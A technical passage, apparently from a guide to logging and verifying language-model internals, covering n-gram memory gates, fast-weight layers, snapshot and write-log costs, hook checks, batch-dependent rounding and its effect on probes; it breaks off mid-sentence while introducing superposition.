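For some lookup memories, a token log isn't enough to recover the row numbers. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that builds them from the hidden state, so the same words can lead to different rows in different contexts. The design projects the state to a new vector, keeps only the sign of each number, and packs the signs into four-bit symbols. Sequences of two or three symbols then select the rows. In the paper's model with vectors of 1,024 numbers, the symbols take 128 bytes per token at each layer that has the memory.

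### What the gates respond to

Cheng and colleagues published heatmaps of the gates in a 27-billion-parameter model. Gate values rose at the completion of familiar phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", and of Chinese idioms and historical names. But the model computes eight gates for every token, and the team displayed those that best matched this pattern, noting that some of the others showed nothing interpretable. The heatmaps are therefore evidence that some gates detect stock phrases, but they provide little information about a typical gate.

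*Lngram* reports a gate that peaked at 0.0853 on "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and at 0.0766 on "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales". These peaks are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rule that counted only gate values above 0.5 as memory reads would miss both. Comparing a gate with its own usual values makes more sense.

Chen and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They recorded the gate and row of every lookup in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a test mostly about little-known people and works, and on samples of English, Chinese and code. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The two-token rows for "The" appeared about half a million times in a reference collection of text, while those for "Pianoplayers" appeared at most 15 times.

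Gates were generally larger for rarer phrases. The rank correlation between a gate and its row's frequency was negative in every layer and type of text tested, but ranged from −0.63 to almost zero. This pattern may not hold for other models. Chen and colleagues cite a small model, trained on 82 million tokens, whose gates were larger for common phrases, though the difference shrank as training went on.

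The same row can also have very different gates in different contexts, which a token log alone doesn't record. Chen and colleagues summed the squares of a token's four gates in block 15, the later of the two layers with a memory. For the phrase "a good", the sum was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason".

Gates are still fairly predictable from the text. Among rows that appeared at least five times in ordinary English, row identity explained 92 percent of the variation in this sum (on a log scale) in block 2 and about 70 percent in block 15. The gates in block 15 therefore add more information to a token log, so an operator who keeps only one set should probably keep those. These percentages exclude rarer rows, which tend to have the largest gates.

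Each gate also applies to all the rows fetched for a token. The 24 rows fetched for "Wales" share four gates, so a researcher can't tell from a high value whether "of Wales" or "Princess of Wales" supplied the useful information. To separate their contributions, the researcher has to multiply each row by its own part of W_V and compare the results.

### What happens without the memory

Suppressing the memory's output tests more directly whether the memory changed the answer, which a high gate doesn't prove. When Cheng and colleagues did this in their 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its original scores on factual questions, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They caution that some of the loss may come from disruption, because the model had never run without its memory in training.

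In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three released models. The table shows scores with the memory and then without it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

| Model | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
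| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

Without its table, DeepSeek's model lost more than half its PopQA score but almost none of its mathematical ability, which suggests that the table mainly stores facts. Chen and colleagues found a larger PopQA drop for the same model, from 52.4 to 15.6, but the two tests were set up differently and had different starting scores. LongCat-Flash-Lite did badly at everything without its table, probably because the rest of its network can't work properly without it, so this result doesn't show that the table stores arithmetic.

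Metis-1.6 is the opposite case. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models that a single researcher built from scratch, both with a memory similar to Engram. The larger model, Logos, had 10.2 billion parameters plus 1.8 billion in the memory. Both models learned to close their gates during training. After pretraining, the average gate value was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the memory fed into the network.

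Deleting the memory from the finished Logos slightly lowered its average prediction loss on 44,684 tokens, from 1.1844 to 1.1838. The most likely next token stayed the same 97.65 percent of the time, so the memory still influenced some individual predictions but had no measurable benefit overall. Vollmer released both models without the memory.

Vollmer suggests two reasons: the layers before the memory already combined neighbouring tokens, which made the lookup redundant, and too many phrases shared the same rows. The gate's design may also have contributed. Engram's gate compares the hidden state with the fetched row, but the Metis gate compares the hidden state with a fixed learned vector, so it can't distinguish useful rows from bad ones. If many rows are noisy, the easiest solution is to close the gate for all of them. The result may not apply to other designs, particularly since a bug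 caused the attention layers to train with a different optimizer than Vollmer intended.

A row log from Metis would not have shown any of this. The model fetched 16 rows for every token throughout training, so its log would have contained as many reads as one from a model that relied on its memory.

Gate values alone can also be misleading about how much the memory contributes, because the contribution also depends on the sizes of the fetched value and the residual stream. Logos runs its layers twice for each token. At one layer, the average gate rose almost eightfold, from 0.0004 on the first run to 0.0031 on the second, but the memory's contribution fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.21 percent of the residual stream's length. Before analysing a gate log, a researcher should therefore measure the length of αv relative to the stream on a sample of text, and check what happens to the model's predictions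 without the memory.

### Documents and notes from outside the model

Many applications also search a document collection or give the model a tool for saving and retrieving notes. The retrieved text comes from outside the network and is added to the prompt, so an ordinary application log can record it. Each log entry should include the token positions the text occupied after any shortening, and the same request ID as the record of the model's internals. If a retrieved contract occupies tokens 412 to 873, for example, a researcher can look up how much attention those positions received. The log should also include a copy or version number of the document, because the collection may change before anyone investigates.

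## Recording weights that change during inference

Besides the KV cache, some models store information from their input in fast weights, which can be a matrix or a small network. Old and new information share the same numbers, so a later write can damage an earlier one. A researcher who wants to see a past state needs either a copy saved at the time or enough recorded data to rebuild it.

### How fast weights store a value

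For each token, a fast-weight layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It also has a function f_W with weights W, which it changes so that f_W(k) moves closer to v:

W′ = W − η∇L(f_W(k), v)

The inner loss L measures how far f_W(k) is from v, and η is the step size. The update is one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, but the model performs it during inference. The layer then reads the memory by computing f_W′(q). The model's ordinary weights stay fixed.

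In the simplest case, f_W(k) = Wk and the inner loss is ½‖Wk − v‖². The update is then W′ = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ, called the delta rule. Suppose W starts at zero, η is 1, and the first token has k₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (3, 1). After the update, W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying W by the query (1, 0) returns the stored value, (3, 1).

The second token has k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0, 2). W returns (1.8, 0.6) for this key, so the error is (−1.8, 1.4). The update changes the rows of W to (1.92, −1.44) and (1.84, 1.12). W now returns (0, 2) for k₂, but it returns (1.92, 1.84) for k₁ instead of (3, 1).

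The second write disturbed the first because the two keys overlap. If k₂ had been (0, 1), at right angles to k₁, both values would have remained intact. A head whose keys have 128 numbers can have at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, so some interference is unavoidable in a long text.

### Which models have fast weights

Linear attention uses the simpler update W′ = W + vkᵀ, which ignores whatever W already returns for the key. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, derive this update as a gradient step on a different inner loss, −(Wk)·v. In the example, k₁ would return (3, 2.2) and k₂ would return (1.8, 2.6), both wrong.

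Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with gradual forgetting:

Wₜ = αWₜ₋₁ + β(v − αWₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

For each token, the layer computes two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. α controls how much the whole matrix fades, and β controls how strongly the layer rewrites the value for one key (*Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, 2026). Kimi Delta Attention uses the same kind of update, according to *STEPQuant* (2026). Mamba layers, a related design, also update a fixed-size state at every token.

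Test-time training (TTT) layers usually replace the matrix with a small neural network. One such design, LaCT, updates the network once per chunk of hundreds or thousands of tokens, which makes better use of a GPU than updating it after every token.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues update a model's feed-forward weights to predict the text it is reading. Their main model takes one gradient step about every 1,000 tokens and changes only the last quarter of its blocks. It also trains on its own reply once it has generated enough tokens to fill a batch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method that uses the last matrix of an existing model's feed-forward blocks as fast weights, updating it chunk by chunk.

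| Design | What changes | When it changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | One matrix per head | Every token | In released models, such as Qwen3.5 |
| Mamba | A fixed-size state in each layer | Every token | In released models, such as Falcon-H1 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
| TTT layers | Usually a small network in each layer | Every token or chunk | Research |
| End-to-end TTT | Feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the blocks | About every 1,000 tokens | Research, with models of up to 3 billion parameters |
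| In-place TTT | The last matrix of existing feed-forward blocks | Every chunk | Research, including tests on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models |

Most of the released models are hybrids that also contain ordinary attention. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and its 9-billion-parameter version has 24 DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026). Outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed model has fast weights.

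Adapters also change a model's weights from one request to the next. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains in advance and the server loads for a particular customer or task. Because the prompt doesn't change the adapter, the operator needs to log only its name and version, provided they keep a copy of it.

### Snapshots and write logs

For a layer with 32 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix stored at 4 bytes per number, one snapshot takes 32 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 2 MiB. A write log instead stores each token's key and value, which takes 32 × (128 + 128) × 4 bytes, or 32 KiB, per token. The step sizes and decay factors add 256 bytes per token. For a conversation of 8,192 tokens, the options compare as follows.

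| Record for one layer | Size | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Full state after every token | 16 GiB | Every state, without recomputing anything |
| Snapshot every 1,024 tokens | 16 MiB | Eight states, but not the changes between them |
| Write log | 258 MiB | Any state, after some recomputing, and the token behind each write |
| Update size and inner loss for each head | 2 MiB | When the memory changed, but not what it stored |

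Saving a snapshot more often than every 64 tokens takes more space than logging the writes. For a matrix of m × n numbers, the break-even point is mn/(m + n) tokens. In-place TTT changes much larger matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, each one is 4,096 × 14,336, so a snapshot takes as much space as the writes from about 3,200 tokens.

A snapshot must be a copy of the state if the model overwrites that state in place, because a hook that saves only a reference would return the latest version every time. Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers overwrite their state this way, so Young (2026) had to copy the whole cache before each experiment in *WriteSAE*.

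*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) explains that efficient layers process a chunk of tokens with ordinary matrix products and carry the state only from one chunk to the next. If the serving software does this during prefill, the states within a chunk never exist in memory. A hook can then copy the state only at chunk boundaries, but a researcher can still reconstruct the states in between from a write log.

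The write log can store the change instead of the raw value. *PACE* (2026) rewrites the Gated DeltaNet update as Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ + uₜkₜᵀ, where uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − αₜWₜ₋₁kₜ) is the part of the value that the memory didn't already return. Storing u takes no more space than storing v, and it lets a researcher split any read into contributions from earlier tokens. If W started at zero, the output for query qₜ is

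Wₜqₜ = Σᵢ dᵢ(kᵢ · qₜ)uᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total decay since token i. The number dᵢ(kᵢ · qₜ) is similar to an attention weight, although it can be negative. Calculating it requires the queries, which add 16 KiB per token.

It is less obvious what a write log should store when a TTT layer's memory is a small network. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, prove that if the network's last layer is linear and has no bias, each update adds an outer product to that layer, as in linear attention. A log would therefore store the input to the last layer in place of the key, and the gradient at its output in place of the value. Rebuilding the whole memory also requires recording the changes to the network's earlier layers.

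Some research designs also require recording which layer made each write. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu et al., 2026) describes a memory shared by all layers, where an early layer can read what a late layer wrote in the previous chunk.

### Update size and inner loss

A minimal record stores the relative size of each update, ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖, and the inner loss before the update. A sudden rise in either can help a researcher decide which part of a conversation to examine.

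Liu and colleagues found that a low inner loss does not mean the model has memorised the text well. When they gave trained models extra gradient steps at each update, the inner loss fell but the models did worse at their tasks. They also trained models from scratch with the sign of the update reversed, so that every write increased the inner loss. A language model trained this way had a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43.

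The second result means that inner loss is a poor measure of what the model remembers, though a researcher can still compare it with its usual range for the same model and kind of text. The writes may still be useful, because the rest of the model can learn to compensate for a reversed sign.

### Rebuilding the state from the tokens

As with other internals, the smallest useful record is usually the token log, but recomputing fast weights from it also requires knowing their starting values. Most designs start each new sequence with the fast weights at zero or at learned values.

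Replay can be very precise. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) compares fast weights computed one token at a time with the same weights computed by a formula that handles 512 tokens at once. After 65,536 tokens, the two sets of weights differed by less than two parts in a million.

Both methods calculated the gradients from the weights at the start of each chunk, so a replay that doesn't follow the original schedule can end up with a very different state. Suppose the two tokens in the earlier example belonged to one chunk. The layer would measure both errors against an empty matrix and end with the rows (3, 0) and (2.2, 1.6), not (1.92, −1.44) and (1.84, 1.12). The log should therefore include the chunk size, the chunk boundaries, and whether queries read the weights from before or after the update. In LaCT, every query in a chunk reads the weights from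 before that chunk.

Other details can also break a replay:

- Some layers use momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one. The models that Cai and colleagues built also carry a separate running copy of the weights, called a master accumulator. A snapshot of W alone isn't enough to continue from that point.
- Zhang and colleagues propose a design that pairs each value with the previous token's key. Rebuilding the matrix from keys and values at the same position would give the wrong result.
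- The user's question can change what the model stores. In *Select-TTT* (2026), Wu, Gao and colleagues describe a version of in-place TTT that writes more strongly when a chunk seems relevant to the question, so the same document leaves different weights after different questions.
- Each state depends on the one before it, so rounding errors can carry forward. A server that compresses its states to save memory, for example to the four bits per number proposed in *PACE*, will also diverge from a replay at full precision.

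An application could also save the fast weights at the end of a session and load them at the start of the next. The operator could then no longer reconstruct the weights from the new session's tokens alone, and would also need a snapshot from the start of that session or the tokens from all earlier ones. Deleting an old conversation's transcript would not remove its effect on the saved weights.

To restart a hybrid model partway through a conversation, a researcher needs the state of every recurrent layer and the KV cache, all saved at the same token. Without them, it is simpler to rerun the conversation from the beginning.

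### Testing what the memory holds

There is little direct evidence about what these states contain. Most of it comes from recent tests on models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and some of the methods have failed on a second model.

The simplest test is to ask the model about something it read earlier, but reading the question also changes the memory. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), Kim and Kothari avoid this during training by asking each question on a separate branch, which they discard afterwards. A researcher could similarly question a copy of a recorded state and then discard the copy. Kim and Kothari also distinguish facts that stay true from facts that change. If a key moves from the pantry to the bedroom, a model that still answers "pantry" has retained the old location but failed to update it.

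Researchers tested a 760-million-parameter LaCT model and a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet. The original models found a single fact planted in a long text 85 and 80 percent of the time, respectively, but scored only 21 and 19 percent on questions about facts scattered through irrelevant text. After training with delayed questions, their scores on the scattered facts rose to 31 and 22 percent. The size of the memory hadn't changed, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the memory had no room for the fact. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at answering questions.

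In a hybrid model, the answer could also come from attention. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested attention's KV cache and the recurrent state separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They gave each model some context, reset one of the two memories and kept the other, and then asked a question.

When looking up a value or list item, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their normal accuracy with only the KV cache and scored zero with only the recurrent state. When told to answer in a particular language, they kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1 percent with only the KV cache. With only the KV cache, a model told to answer in French could still name French as the requested language, but it replied in English.

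The recurrent state seemed to store approximate information about the words in the context. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only this state wrongly identified "sleep" as one of the listed words.

Resetting half of a model's memory creates a combination that never occurred in training, which could explain some of these failures. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context in the language specified in the second. For these two models, a snapshot of the recurrent state is therefore more useful for finding the effect of an instruction than for finding a fact such as a phone number.

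The recurrent layers may still help with retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models, the recurrent state carries the target that attention uses to form its query. This is compatible with the KV-only result, because the recurrent layers in that test still processed the question.

### Decoding the state

With a write log and a snapshot, a researcher can test individual associations without running the rest of the model. Multiplying the matrix by an old key and comparing the result with the original value shows how much of the association has survived. But the model may never read the memory with a similar key. Liu and colleagues found that queries and keys had clearly different distributions in a LaCT model for generating images. Recorded queries are therefore a better choice for explaining the model's output.

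Such a read still produces a vector. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) translate states into words with a Jacobian lens. They measure how small changes to a state affect the model's final residual stream, average these effects over 1,000 passages, and use the average to convert a recorded state into a score for each word in the vocabulary.

The lens was tested on concepts that a model needs but doesn't write. One prompt asks which country borders the state where the Space Needle is, and the hidden concept is "Seattle". On order-of-operations problems, the lens scored 0.80 out of 1 when it read Mamba-2's recurrent state and 0.46 when it read the residual stream. Reading the state also gave higher scores on the other five kinds of task, but the score on poetry was only 0.10, about 0.05 above a control that scrambled the state.

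Causal tests gave weaker results. Editing the state could make a model name a different concept, but the model often failed to use the new concept in its next step. For example, if an edit replaces "Brazil" with "Mexico" in a question about the country's language, the answer should change to "Spanish", but in tests like this the models often answered with the new concept itself (here, "Mexico"). Finding a word in the state with the lens is therefore only weak evidence that the model is reasoning with it.

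*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct the input text from a model's final state. Comparing the reconstruction with the original can show which kinds of words the model tends to forget. The reconstruction also shows that snapshots of the state, like other activations, can reveal a user's text.

### Interpreting individual writes

Young trained a sparse autoencoder on the states of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each of its features, which he calls atoms, is an outer product of two vectors and has the same shape as one of the model's own writes, so he could test an atom causally by substituting it for the write at a given token. In 92.4 percent of 4,851 trials, this substitution changed the model's next-token probabilities less than deleting the write did.

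Doing better than deletion is a low standard. At the first of the three layers tested, the median KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.07 with the atom and 2.82 with the write deleted, so both changed the predictions a good deal. When the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start, fewer than 1 percent of its atoms closely matched the earlier ones. A label for one atom therefore describes that particular autoencoder more than it describes the model.

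The method also failed on the larger Qwen3.5-4B, where the atom did better than deletion only 48 percent of the time. The larger model's autoencoder reconstructed states more accurately than the smaller model's did, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the atoms can replace real writes.

### Interference and forgetting

Wu and colleagues measured interference in Llama-3.1-8B with in-place TTT, using questions about long chat histories. They knew which chunks contained the answers, so they could vary the strength of writes from those chunks and from irrelevant ones separately. Strengthening the writes from chunks with answers raised accuracy from 33.6 to 37.8 percent, while strengthening those from irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8 to 29.6 percent. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact because of what it read before or after that fact, and a record of the fact's own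 write would not show the cause.

Forgetting through decay is easier to follow because the log needs only one number per head for each token. If α stays at 0.999, 61 percent of a write remains after 500 tokens, but at 0.99 less than 1 percent does. Later writes with similar keys can also change what remains, so a researcher still has to rebuild the matrix and read it to find out whether a particular value survived.

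## Checking that the record matches what the model did

A capture tool can run without errors and still save the wrong numbers. It may shift every vector by one token, label layer 19 as layer 20, or change the model's output while copying activations. A probe will still give plausible scores on such a record, so it is best to look for these mistakes before the analysis. A researcher should compare the model's output with and without hooks, check the token alignment and layer names, look for missing positions, and recompute the activations from the saved tokens to compare them with the record. A few dozen prompts are enough for a first pass.

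### Output with and without hooks

The researcher sends the same prompts one at a time with the hooks off and then on, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token) and no prefix caching. The logits should match bit for bit. Comparing only the text can miss small changes in the logits, which usually leave the most likely token the same. It also helps to run the prompts twice with the hooks off. If those two runs differ, something other than the hooks is changing the logits.

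A hook that only copies values can still fail this test. Compilers speed up a model by fusing operations, which keeps the values between them on the chip, often at 32 bits. A hook between two of these operations forces the GPU to write the value to memory in the model's storage format, usually bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A value of 3.14159 becomes 3.140625, and the next operation may start from the rounded number.

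Yu and colleagues checked DMI-Lib's hook positions this way on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. In 32-bit arithmetic, hooks at every position they could record left the output identical. In bf16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the output, but hooks on the value vectors, attention outputs, feed-forward activations and logits did not. This is probably because Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys and then rotates them to encode position, which gives the compiler steps to merge that the value vectors don't go through.

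A larger model or a new engine version needs its own test, particularly for the residual stream, because engines often merge the addition to the stream with the normalisation that follows. If a hook fails, the easiest fix is to move it to a point where the model already writes to memory. For example, a researcher can record a layer's input and compute the queries from it later.

### Token alignment

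Before the first layer, the residual stream contains only the token's embedding. Row 57 of a record taken there should match the embedding of the token at position 57, after any fixed scaling the model applies. If the record is off by one, each row matches the embedding of the previous or next token instead. If the tool has mixed up requests, some rows match tokens from another prompt, so the test should include several different prompts in one batch.

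Padding can cause larger shifts. If the software pads a 20-token prompt on the left to 128 tokens, the prompt occupies the last 20 rows, and a script that reads the first 20 gets only padding.

### Layer names

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers but 37 hidden states, because Hugging Face's software counts the embedding as hidden state 0. "Layer 20" could therefore mean the output of the 20th layer or, if layer numbers start at zero, the 21st.

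The KV cache can show which layer a recorded vector came from. In a model with ordinary attention, each layer computes its value vectors from the residual stream h that enters it, using v = W_V norm(h). The researcher can apply this formula to the recorded vector and compare the result with the cache. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), keys and values rebuilt from the stream matched the cached ones exactly in every full-attention model tested, including models with 4-bit weights. A serving engine may introduce small rounding differences, but a mislabelled vector will clearly not match the cache of the layer on its label and will match that of a neighbouring layer.

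### Missing positions

As with routing logs, a prompt of n tokens and a reply of m tokens should give n + m − 1 rows. A record with fewer rows has gaps, which can come from cached prompts, interrupted requests or requests the tool dropped under load.

Gaps are harder to notice when the record has the right length but some rows contain zeros or data left over from an earlier request. To find them, the researcher can fill the capture buffer with NaN ("not a number") before each step. If a row still contains NaN afterwards, the tool probably didn't write it. The researcher can also send the same prompt twice with prefix caching on. The second record should have a gap, and if it looks complete, the researcher needs to find out where the extra rows came from.

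### Why the batch changes the numbers

Even a correct recomputation rarely gives exactly the same activations, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. In bf16, the next number after 256 is 258, and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums at higher precision, so real differences are much smaller, but they can arise in every layer.

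The order of addition depends partly on the other requests in the batch. Engines split long sums into parts that run in parallel, and they choose the split based on how much work the batch contains. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several such choices, including how attention divides the keys, which settings the expert layers use, and how GPUs combine their partial results. Changing only the load on an SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K.

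The AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers varying load the main reason that model services give different outputs for the same input (quoted in Willison, 2025). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also cites the company's test, in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different replies.

Batch-invariant kernels avoid this by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test that runs a prompt 50 times in different batches and counts the distinct outputs. Qwen3-8B gave as many as 18 distinct outputs with ordinary kernels, but only one in every case with batch-invariant kernels.

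These kernels are slower. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 percent on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs, where each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps faster kernels and fixes the engine's choices in advance. *DeepSeek-V4* reports negligible overhead from batch-invariant decoding kernels that DeepSeek wrote for its own model. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the shape of the batch.

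On a shared server, a single request that needs determinism can slow down everyone else's. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56 percent drop in throughput when one such request joined a batch.

The slowdown from a deterministic mode matters little for a test of a few dozen prompts, but the mode can hide the effect of a hook. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta and runs some models without the compiler on certain GPUs. In those cases, a hook may have no compiler fusion to disrupt. The comparison with and without hooks should therefore use the same mode as the real recording.

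### How rounding affects probes

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether these differences matter for probes. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. Each model ran in 32-bit precision, bf16 and fp16, another 16-bit format with finer steps but a smaller range than bf16. Khatri recorded the residual stream at four depths, for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The 768 probes classified film reviews by sentiment or text messages as spam. Khatri trained each probe on one configuration and tested it on the others.

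In bf16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1 percent of inputs. By token 20, the two runs had produced different tokens for 25 percent of inputs. In fp16, the figures were 0.4 and 3.6 percent, and in 32-bit precision no token changed.

Most changes in the probes' verdicts came from differences in the generated text. Across all changes of batch size and number format, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed at the last prompt token, before any text was generated. At token 20, 12.9 percent changed where the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15 percent where the text matched at every recorded position. For batch-size changes in bf16 alone, the figures were 0.14 percent at the last prompt token and 13.2 percent where the text differed.

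Most of these changes did not show up in average accuracy. At token 20, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. It is therefore better to check a monitor by comparing its verdicts one by one.

Nearest-neighbour searches, which find the recorded vectors most similar to a given one, were less stable than probe scores. When two bf16 runs used different batch sizes, the overlap between an input's ten nearest neighbours in each run (1 means identical sets) was 0.95 at the prompt. By token 20 it was 0.45, largely because the text had diverged.

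In fp16, Gemma's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and every vector recorded from the middle of the network onwards became NaN. Khatri discarded these runs. The NaNs are easy to detect, but a script that replaces them with zero would hide the failure.

The probe results are reassuring for prompts, but both tasks were easy and the batches were smaller than a busy server would run. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they have to keep false alarms rare on harder examples. Mixture-of-experts models may also be less stable, since rounding can send a token to a different expert.

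### Recomputing from the saved tokens

For the recomputation test, the researcher has to supply the recorded tokens of both the prompt and the reply as input. If the researcher supplies only the prompt, the model may write a different reply, and the new activations will then belong to that reply.

The saved vector a and the recomputed vector b can be compared by their relative distance, ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖. At the third layer, Khatri found distances of about 0.003 from rounding in bf16 and about 1 when the two runs were processing different tokens, with few values in between. A threshold of 0.1 separated the two cases well. The pattern of distances helps identify the fault:

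- A large distance at one position suggests a wrong token.
- Large distances everywhere suggest an alignment or layer error.
- A small but consistent excess over the usual rounding noise suggests different weights or a different number format.

Recognising a small excess requires knowing how much noise is normal. Karvonen and colleagues measure this by running trusted copies of the model on every acceptable type of GPU and configuration. They flag a result only if it falls outside the range of those runs.

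A rerun is unlikely to match the original run exactly in the engines' standard modes, even on the same hardware. The original run generated the reply one token at a time, but the rerun processes the tokens in parallel and so groups the additions differently. When Xin and colleagues recomputed replies with separate training software, only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of the token probabilities matched bit for bit.

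These differences can matter when a researcher wants the model to continue from the middle of a reply. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026), bf16 models often continued differently from a recomputed state than from the original one, even though the tokens so far were identical. Copying the original KV cache into the rerun restored the original continuation in every case tested. Parallel recomputation is usually good enough for reading a probe, but researchers who want to branch from the original state should save its KV cache.

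An operator can also save a small fingerprint of the activations so that others can later check a recomputation against it. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores the 128 largest values of the final activation once every 32 tokens. The full vector would take 8,192 bytes per token in Llama-3.1-8B, while Karvonen and colleagues say fingerprints usually take 5 to 20 bytes per token. A matching fingerprint shows that the activations fit the text, but not that the model wrote it, because anyone can run the model on their own text and save the fingerprint.

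### Quantised models

Many servers quantise a model, which means storing its weights or KV cache in 8 or 4 bits per number to save memory. Recomputing the activations with the original 16-bit weights gives the internals of a slightly different model. Controlling the batch size doesn't remove this mismatch, because the weights differ.

Karvonen and colleagues could tell a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly using activation fingerprints from just two output tokens. Using the text alone, they needed about 300 tokens. Four-bit weights therefore change the activations much more than ordinary rounding does. Khatri didn't test quantised weights, so the probes in that study may not be as stable on a quantised model. A researcher who trained a probe on the original model should test it again on the quantised one.

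### Metadata for each record

DMI-Lib's labels are enough to put the pieces of a tensor back together, but recomputing the activations requires more information.

| Metadata | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Request ID and token positions | Matching vectors to text |
| All token IDs, including hidden formatting tokens | Forcing a rerun along the same text |
| Tensor name, layer-numbering rule, and whether the copy came before or after normalisation | Identifying the place in the network |
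| Shape, number format and GPU rank | Reading the bytes and joining the pieces |
| Missing positions and the reason for each | Telling a gap from a real zero |
| Exact weights, adapter and quantisation | Loading the same model |
| Engine version, attention kernel, compiler settings and active hooks | Repeating the same operations |
| GPU type and number of GPUs | Explaining small numerical differences |
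| Batch size at each step, prefill chunks, cached tokens and speculative decoding | Reproducing the order of additions |

The hardware belongs in the record because splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can change its output, even under greedy decoding (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*). The type of GPU can matter too. With batch-invariant mode on, a vLLM test that compares output with and without speculative decoding sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware (monishver11, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*).

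LMSYS explains that when SGLang's normal scheduler splits prompts into chunks for prefill, it may cut one user's prompt at a point that depends on the length of another's. The position of the cut changes how attention groups the keys.

Token IDs are the hardest of these to do without. Khatri hadn't saved them and had to work them out from the stored logits, which existed only for the four recorded positions. If two replies differed at token 7 and matched again by token 10, Khatri would have counted their text as the same.

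## Why most recorded events say little on their own

An accurate record can still explain very little. Suppose a log shows that one of the 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V3's residual stream jumped at layer 30 when the model processed the word "poison". The jump could be related to danger, to chemistry or to the fact that "poison" is a noun, and the model may not use that number for anything. The 61 layers also produce 437,248 such numbers per token, so a few would jump at almost any word by chance.

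### One number with several meanings

A neuron is a single number in an activation, usually inside a feed-forward layer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Most experts in mixture-of-experts models seem to do the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

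The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ,

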